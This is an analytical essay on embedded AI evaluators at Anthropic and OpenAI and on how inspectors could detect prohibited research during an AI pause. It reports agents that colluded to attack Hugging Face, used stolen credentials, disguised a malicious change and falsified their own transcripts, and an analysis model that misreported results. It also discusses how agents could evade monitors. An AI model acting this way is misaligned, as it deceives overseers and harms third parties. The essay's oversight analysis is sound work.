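On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match him, and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

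The AI Evaluator Forum then published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk assessors, including one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Under its terms, companies could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators could speak directly to the board, and a company could not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion. The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

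The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September mentions "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord does not explain how such reviews should work, leaving the details to private negotiation.

Two people familiar with those talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, a position far from their pledges. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by firms that were new to it. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential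 information, not to approve whole reports. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

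Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Most outside evaluators have had much less access.

The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (the design of the network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the matter justifies it, after an internal review. It also keeps the six evaluators apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work.

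METR needs permission to see details of a model's architecture. This may not matter much when testing whether Claude, Anthropic's model, deceives its users, but it would matter a great deal under a research pause. The Transformer was a new architecture, and a company secretly developing a better one could keep the most telling evidence among those restricted details. METR might still notice the experiments in the company's internal systems, but it would then have to ask the company what it was testing.

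METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, and the others have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also creating a middle tier, whose members will see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore holds for METR but not yet for SecureBio, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

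Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal power to compel answers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He offers no figures and his firm works in a related field, but the experience at Millstone supports his argument. Four resident inspectors there had much less to read and still failed to stop a conspicuous breach.

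### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this access would be "based on what each evaluation needs". The organisations' own accounts show how much this condition limits their access.

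Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will examine:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
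- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will get the relevant code, data and training results, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. But it can examine only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

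TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants evaluators to have an employee's access to all useful data, logs and documents, so that an assessment still works if a developer tries to hide something unfavourable. The pilot gives Apollo less access than it had asked for, because OpenAI decides what is relevant. This problem would be worse for an enforcer, since a company breaking a pause would have a strong incentive to call incriminating records irrelevant.

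Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will begin a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access during the pilot and will publicly report any requests that OpenAI refuses.

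Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. For a safety assessment, this is a reasonable second-best because someone outside OpenAI's management will read everything. But under a research pause, a secretly trained model would be an internal-only model, so the rule would forbid Transluce from publishing the finding the enforcer wanted.

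METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records. OpenAI has also agreed in outline to a second assessment, of the monitors themselves. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI concedes that the work on the training run will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, Mother Jones found. METR said in that proposal that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

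Goodfire, whose researchers study the computations inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. Debugging can make models safer, but the public learns little from it about whether the company has behaved well.

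### Whom the assessors may talk to

The strictest rules concern conversations. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

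Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If the engineer who found agents running forbidden experiments overnight worked at OpenAI and were not on the approved list, she could not tell Apollo's staff what she had seen without OpenAI learning that she wanted to talk. If she were on the list, Apollo's staff could hear her account, but to verify it they would need either OpenAI's confirmation or the cluster's logs, and the logs might fall outside the agreed scope. Asking OpenAI for confirmation could work well if a team had acted without approval, but it would warn the company's leaders if they had ordered the research themselves.

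There are sensible reasons for some rule of this kind, but they don't explain why an employee should need approval before speaking privately. Employees can be mistaken, and a published report that repeats one person's misunderstanding could harm a company. A formal attestation also gives outsiders a statement to hold the company to, and a false one about catastrophic risk might breach California's SB 53.

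Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages would be especially useful to an enforcer because people hiding a project still have to coordinate it. An employee who wonders about a colleague's work may also mention it in a chat long before reporting it.

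OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has an obvious grievance, but Transluce, which has none and needs OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment it hopes to begin in early 2027, also says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

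### What the companies are afraid of

Both companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, which is understandable because METR now works inside Anthropic and is also assessing OpenAI. Reuters reported two remedies under discussion: having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Observers would make frank conversation with staff almost impossible. The ban would do less damage to any one assessment, but few organisations can do this work, so there would soon be none left available.

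Evaluators can also lose information by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a small nonprofit that holds several AI companies' secrets would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

Cases are harder to settle when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. One example is how the technique that made OpenAI's newest model harder to monitor works, which both a competitor and anyone judging the model's safety would want to know. Negotiators can narrow the categories for redaction, but someone still has to decide these overlapping cases, and at present the company does.

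A government could ease some of these fears by using its own officials, who do not sell their services to competitors, making it a crime for them to disclose what they see, and restricting the jobs they take afterwards. Those measures would justify giving inspectors access to architecture that is closed to private evaluators.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Accenture was already a major commercial partner. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025).

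Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. This appears to break the evaluators' condition against other significant business with the company under assessment. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own criteria, which, by Clubic's summary, include no financial or operational dependence. A harsh report could endanger a partnership worth much more than the evaluation fee, though Accenture might still do honest work. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported false readings.

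The nonprofits do not charge the companies a fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It also secured commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, so offending a company would not threaten its funding. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a temporary workspace.

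Outside evaluators still depend on companies inviting them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research admitted that, when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack, the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redactions, though they stood by their findings. Their admission is evidence that unpaid evaluators can feel this pressure, and it counts for more than a critic's suspicion.

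One such critic, Bak-Coleman (2026), objects to the field as a whole in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He points out that many evaluation groups share board members, hire former AI company staff, and rely on donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

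These are real gaps, and a one- or two-year ban on taking a job at an inspected company would close one of them. But Bak-Coleman illustrates the danger with an invented family of rag dolls rather than a report that somebody softened. Donors could also bias reports in either direction, since those who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming report and those who own shares in an AI company would profit from a reassuring one.

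The companies' power to choose their evaluators is harder for the evaluators to fix. OpenAI picked its four assessors. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. A regulator could take the choice of evaluators away from the companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

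### How far the terms fall short of inspection

All these pilots assess whether models behave safely and whether the company's safeguards work. They were not designed to find forbidden research, and a company could pass them all while secretly improving its training methods. The table compares their terms with the powers a resident inspector would need during a pause.

| What a pause inspector would need | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
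|---|---|---|
| Legal right of entry | None; access depends on Anthropic's consent | None; access depends on OpenAI's consent |
| Unannounced access | Standing access to an office and internal systems, except excluded material | Only agreed models, records and periods |
| Private interviews | Staff encouraged to share information, with no duty to answer | Apollo: approved employees; OpenAI must know about others |
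| Code and architecture | Systems open to Anthropic's risk teams; architecture only by special approval | Relevant code and data; OpenAI can withhold some for security or trade secrets |
| Power to report to government | No official role; can publish, subject to narrow redactions | No official role; can publish, subject to redactions and limits on internal models |
| Power to stop work | None | None |

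METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to that of a resident inspector, and METR might well notice a breach of a pause even if it was not looking for one. Its staff see roughly what an internal risk team sees, and one purpose of METR's new funding is to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If METR's staff came across agents testing training methods in defiance of a pause, Anthropic could not veto a report about it. At OpenAI, METR will study a single declared training run, so its assignment would not cover an undeclared one.

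Time limits also matter, because a company that wanted to hide something could wait for the evaluator to leave. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to mid-January. Apollo's four months would be harder to wait out, and a permanent posting harder still. But without a legal right of entry, even a permanent posting lasts only as long as the company consents, and the company would be most tempted to withdraw consent when an evaluator was getting close to finding something.

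### What Congress might require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting, is the bill closest to the subject of a research pause. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement and expand the reporting of safety incidents. The bill would override state laws only where they are less strict, so California's ban on misleading safety statements would have a better chance of surviving than under the sponsors' earlier package.

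As of 1 December 2026, Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. If the bill and Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, they will have to start again in the next one.

The new Congress may be more open to regulating AI. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House in November and will hold 56 in the Senate, but neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. NPR took the accord that Donald Trump signed in September as a signal that he did not intend to regulate for now. A business group called the Leadership Now Project wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. This power would keep a dangerous model off the market but would not stop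 a company from using it internally for research.

Some authorities can already demand evidence. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read. But this usually happens months or years after the events, when a covert project may have finished.

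Mandatory audits of recursive self-improvement could start before a pause began. To find out how much of a company's research its AI systems do, an auditor would have to read the experiment logs and agent transcripts that would also reveal a breach of a pause. Repeated audits would supply a baseline, so an inspector could ask why the agents' use of chips had not fallen when the pause took effect. Their usefulness would depend on who appointed the auditor and whether the company could withhold its architecture. Congress would still have to pass a separate law to forbid the research.

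## Whether outsiders can recognize prohibited research

An auditor with access to every experiment log still has to work out which experiments break the order. The auditor must find the relevant activity among the company's other work, understand what it changes, and judge whether the order forbids it. An inspector can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse found the rust and the clogged filters but did not understand what they meant.

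### Five hard cases

All of the following could happen at an honest company in the first month of a pause.

If an engineer rewrites the code that runs a model on its chips so that customers get answers 20% faster, an inspector can find the change in the company's code records and understand it by timing the model before and after. Judging whether the change is prohibited research is harder. The same code will probably also speed up training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times. That would make the next frontier model cheaper to train, even if the engineer only meant to serve customers.

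Suppose a safety team trains small models to test a monitoring method, and one batch learns in half the usual number of steps. The experiment is on the company's declared list and broke no rule when it began. An inspector would notice the speedup only by checking how quickly the models learned, which was not the point of the experiment, and knowing what speed is normal. The pause order would then have to specify whether the team may rerun the experiment to find out why the models learned faster. The team may need the answer to trust its safety result, but the same investigation is how someone would develop a better training method.

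An evaluation team builds a suite of test tasks with an automatic scorer. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks and a scorer, so another team can train a model on the suite without changing it. An inspector who watched the evaluation team build the suite would learn nothing about this later use. Once someone finds the reuse, it is easy to understand, because the training job's settings list the tasks. The order must also settle whether a company may keep building thousands of new test tasks while it is barred from training on them.

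A product team fine-tunes a released model, training it further on a small set of corrected answers to tax questions, and the updated model also becomes better at mathematics and programming. The team has recorded the job and has an honest purpose. An inspector would discover the wider gain only by testing the model on subjects unrelated to the update, and could judge it only if the order stated how much improvement is too much.

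Suppose an agent that repairs the company's software writes a small program to search error logs, then saves it for other agents to use. Over a month, agents add hundreds of such tools and begin finishing their work twice as fast, although nobody has retrained the model. Each tool is trivial, so an inspector examining them one at a time would see nothing wrong. The inspector would also have an enormous record to search. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Whether the tools violate the order depends on whether its definition of the AI system includes them.

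If the company is honest, only the agents' tools are hard to find. The other cases leave ordinary records that the company would hand over, but the inspector would have trouble working out what the records or the order mean. Wider access would not help much with that.

### Three ways of writing the rule

An order could forbid work based on its purpose, such as any work intended to make frontier models more capable. It could forbid an activity, such as an agent starting a training run. Or it could limit results, so that no model may score more than a certain amount above its level at the start of the pause. The answers in the five cases differ by version.

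| Case | Rule by purpose | Rule by activity: no agent may start a training run | Rule by result: no model may gain more than a set amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster inference code | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, since the model's answers are no better |
| Safety experiment that yields a better training method | Permitted until someone develops the method for its own sake | Forbidden if an agent started it, permitted if a person did | Permitted until someone uses the method on a tested model |
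| Evaluation suite reused for training | Suite permitted, reuse forbidden | Permitted if a person starts the run | Forbidden if scores rise enough |
| Fine-tune that raises general ability | Permitted | Permitted if a person starts the run | Forbidden if the gain exceeds the limit |
| Agent that improves its own tools | Depends on what the tools are for | Permitted | Forbidden only if the tests allow the tools and the gain is large |

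An inspector applying a rule based on purpose must know why people did the work and what else it could be used for. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty, and the visitors to Soviet laboratories could not disprove the peaceful explanations they heard. AI agents may leave better evidence, because they often write out their reasons as they work. But an agent's reasons come largely from its instructions, which may not include all of its manager's reasons. A rule based on purpose also wrongly permits capability gains that are side effects of honest work, such as the faster inference code. It may wrongly forbid a project meant to make a model admit when it is unsure, if the plan openly states that the model should also become more accurate.

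The activity rule requires much less expertise. The inspector needs complete records of which account started each run but does not have to understand the research. However, a person can still start the same run, so the rule permits a lot of work that a pause should stop. It would also forbid an agent from retraining the monitor that checks other agents for misbehaviour, which could make the company less safe. Lawmakers could reduce both errors by limiting the computing power of any run, whoever starts it, and exempting named monitoring systems.

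A rule that defines prohibited research by its results requires good tests, scores from before the pause and access to unreleased models. METR, the evaluation group that now has staff inside Anthropic, came close to making this kind of measurement in a separate study published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

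The estimate is quite imprecise. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and notes that the released models alone could support the view that progress had not sped up at all apart from one jump. METR's team disagreed about parts of the analysis. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions would make the work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

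A complete halt would be easier to verify than a change in the pace of research. If prohibited research had stopped, benchmark scores should stay flat apart from the effects of permitted updates, so inspectors would not need to know exactly how fast scores had been rising before. But scores show a breach only after it has succeeded. They don't show who did the work, or whether someone has found a new method that nobody has yet used on a large model.

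The most workable order would probably forbid activities by default and let companies apply for exemptions by purpose, with test scores as a backup. A company would then have to explain its purpose before a run, whereas under a rule based only on purpose, the inspector would have to prove intent afterwards.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Nobody has tried to enforce any of these rules. The closest test of whether outsiders can recognise what AI agents are doing is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

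The outside investigators knew much more at the start than a pause inspector would. OpenAI had already identified the attack and its approximate dates, and it wanted their help. They had seven agreed questions to answer and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data.

The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

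At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author.

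An inspector could borrow this test during a pause by picking random changes to the company's training code and asking which declared experiment led to each. Changes that nobody could trace to an experiment would suggest that the list of declared experiments was incomplete, even if the inspector did not understand what the changes did.

Understanding the messages took longer than collecting them. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often, and for more than a week the investigators, who are experienced AI researchers, assumed that it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

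The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A general search for deception missed agents that had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, and a more specific search later found at least 96 cases. The investigators ran 12 searches on the full set but had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

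GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other attacking agents had approved it.

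The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say people could not have done the job in the time available. Their broad account seems reliable because they could check it against the messages and transcripts and with OpenAI's staff. Their findings about rare behaviour are weaker, which is a problem for an enforcer looking for a few prohibited experiments.

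The investigation was also slow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August. That was four weeks after the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months. An enforcer could not hold up every disputed experiment for that long.

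### Anthropic's attempt to classify its research

The Hugging Face investigators studied one incident, while Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to classify AI research across a whole company. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

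Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. It found that Claude led 26% of the measured work (level 4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

Outsiders should treat the exact figures with caution. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's models were in effect rating themselves. Work records are still better evidence than employees' answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers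 to such questions.

The index suggests that a company can sort a very large body of research automatically, but it sorts by how much of the work AI does, so Level 4 work could be safety research or a new way to train a frontier model. The index also shows a problem with the rule that no agent may start a training run. If a person's approval counts as starting the run, much of the work that Claude leads could continue as before.

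Anthropic estimated how much of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. In a sample week in July, the share was about 6% overall and about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. A pause that exempted safety work would require the same division. The label did not determine whether a project could continue in July, but it would during such a pause, so teams would have a strong reason to call their work safety work.

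*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, including capital's share of AI research spending, where capital would mostly mean computing costs. Such aggregate figures, like those for the agents' use of chips, might reveal a company that had ignored the order, but not ten prohibited experiments among thousands.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 experiments a week and that 10 of them are prohibited. A reviewer flags 80% of the prohibited experiments and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. That gives

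0.80 × 10 = 8 true flags

and

0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones.

Only about 4% of the flags are correct, even though the reviewer seems accurate. Permitted experiments outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Catching all ten prohibited experiments would add only two true flags, while halving the rate of false flags to 1% would remove about 100 false ones. An enforcer should therefore work on reducing false flags first.

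The burden falls mainly on the inspectors. If each flag took one person half a day to settle, 208 flags would take 104 working days, or a full week's work for about 21 people. The company would have 2% of its permitted experiments briefly delayed, which seems bearable as long as nobody announces each flag as a suspected breach.

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for prohibited research. For one real comparison, investigators in the Hugging Face case searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about the misbehaviour. The search returned ten results, of which between three and six were real. That rate of 30–60% is much better than 4%, but the question was much simpler than whether an experiment breaks a pause.

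Inspectors can do better by counting the flags each team receives. Suppose 200 teams each run 50 of the 10,000 experiments. A team doing only permitted work would receive one false flag a week on average, while a team responsible for all ten prohibited experiments would receive about nine flags. An innocent team would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of receiving eight or more if false flags were random. They would not be, because some permitted work resembles prohibited work. A safety team that studies training methods, for example, might set off the reviewer every week, and inspectors would have to learn which teams these were.

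### Plans, tips and unexplained gains

Medical researchers register a clinical trial before it begins, so that others can later compare what they did with what they planned. A pause order could require the same for AI experiments. Each plan would state the question, what the experiment would change, how the team would measure the result and what would happen to anything useful it found.

Suppose that 500 of the week's 10,000 experiments depart from their plans, including eight of the ten prohibited ones. A reviewer who examines only those 500 would raise about six true flags and ten false ones, so nearly 40% of the flags would be correct. But the two prohibited experiments that match their plans would not be reviewed, and the expected number of prohibited experiments caught would fall from 8 to 6.4. Random checks on the other 9,500 would recover a little of that loss.

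Plans would also help with the hard cases. The safety team's plan could require it to stop and report if its models learned unexpectedly fast. The evaluation team's plan could list who may use the suite and for what. An inspector would then have to compare what a team did with its plan, which is easier than judging what somebody intended. But research rarely goes as planned. Teams change direction for good reasons, and a strict system would either flag them constantly or push them to write plans too vague to be useful. Agents could write most of the plans, so the paperwork need not be much of a burden.

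A tip from an employee narrows the search further. Suppose an employee points to a cluster that ran 100 experiments that week, five of them prohibited. The reviewer would correctly flag four of the five and wrongly flag about two others. If a similar tip turned out to be mistaken, checking it would add two more false flags. Half of all the flags would still be correct, compared with 4% without tips. A tip therefore doesn't need to be very reliable to be worth checking, provided that inspectors can open the cluster's records quickly.

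A sudden improvement in a company's models gives much vaguer guidance, because it does not point to any experiment. Inspectors can infer from it that there is probably more prohibited research to find. If a gain led them to expect 40 prohibited experiments among the 10,000 instead of ten, the same reviewer would produce 32 true flags and about 199 false ones, so 14% of the flags would be correct.

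Inspectors can call a gain unexplained only if they know how much improvement to expect, and specialists have recently been wrong about that. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. During a pause, inspectors might have taken the unexpected gain as evidence of cheating when the forecast was just too low. Measurements from before the pause would make this mistake less likely.

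### AI reviewers

People could not read 10,000 experiments a week, so AI would have to do the first review. Even at Anthropic, human review of the code that Claude writes has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of the scale. Mint reports that one system checks every action before an agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed in August. Another checks transcripts afterwards and selects roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Anthropic designed this system to catch misbehaving agents, and an agent doing banned research at its manager's request may not be misbehaving in that sense. If inspectors relied on a similar system, they would need to test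 what it discards as well as what it passes on.

The cost of review seems manageable. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing 10,000 experiments a week would cost about $3 million if each produced one transcript of similar length. Most transcripts would probably be shorter, and a routine check would require fewer questions.

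Besides reading documents, an AI reviewer could rerun a small declared experiment so that an inspector can check whether the experiment did what the plan described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and try to reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result does not reveal its intended use, so this check works best with a rule that covers activities rather than purposes.

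The reviewer's independence would be a problem. About 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used to study them. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. They also needed OpenAI to supply credits, raise their rate limits and switch off safety filters that blocked their work. An enforcer should bring its own model, preferably from a company that is not under inspection, and the chips to run it.

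Officials should also measure the reviewer's error rates before relying on it. They could assemble a few hundred old experiments, have specialists agree on which ones the order would have forbidden, and mix these with the week's work. The results would soon show whether the reviewer really caught 80% of the forbidden experiments and wrongly flagged 2% of the permitted ones. If the specialists disagreed about many of the old experiments, the problem would be the order, and a better reviewer would not fix it.

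### Who could do the inspecting

The number of qualified inspectors depends heavily on how lawmakers write the rule. Many software engineers could read job records and check whether an agent had started a run. Far fewer people could recognise a better training method in a safety experiment, and most of them learned how at the companies under inspection.

At 21 people per company, four companies would need 84, less than 2% of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but far fewer independent specialists are available. Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, was also the outside researcher whom some of OpenAI's dismissed employees had contacted on Signal. With so few specialists, an enforcer cannot easily replace one who has a conflict of interest.

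A pause would make more specialists available, since researchers could no longer do some of the work they were hired to do. A government could recruit them, but they might expect to return when the pause ended and be reluctant to accuse a future employer. Many would also own shares in AI companies. Anthropic was preparing in November for what Chan and Huamani say could be the largest stock market debut ever, and an inspector who held its shares could lose a lot of money by reporting a breach there, or profit from reporting one at a competitor.

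Ties to a company do not always make a reviewer lenient. METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected its Hugging Face report, yet in its May review it said plainly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave hardly anyone able to judge the hard cases. The enforcer could require inspectors to sell their shares and send them to companies where they have never worked. For disputed experiments, it could have two specialists from different companies decide separately, and it could record how often they disagree.
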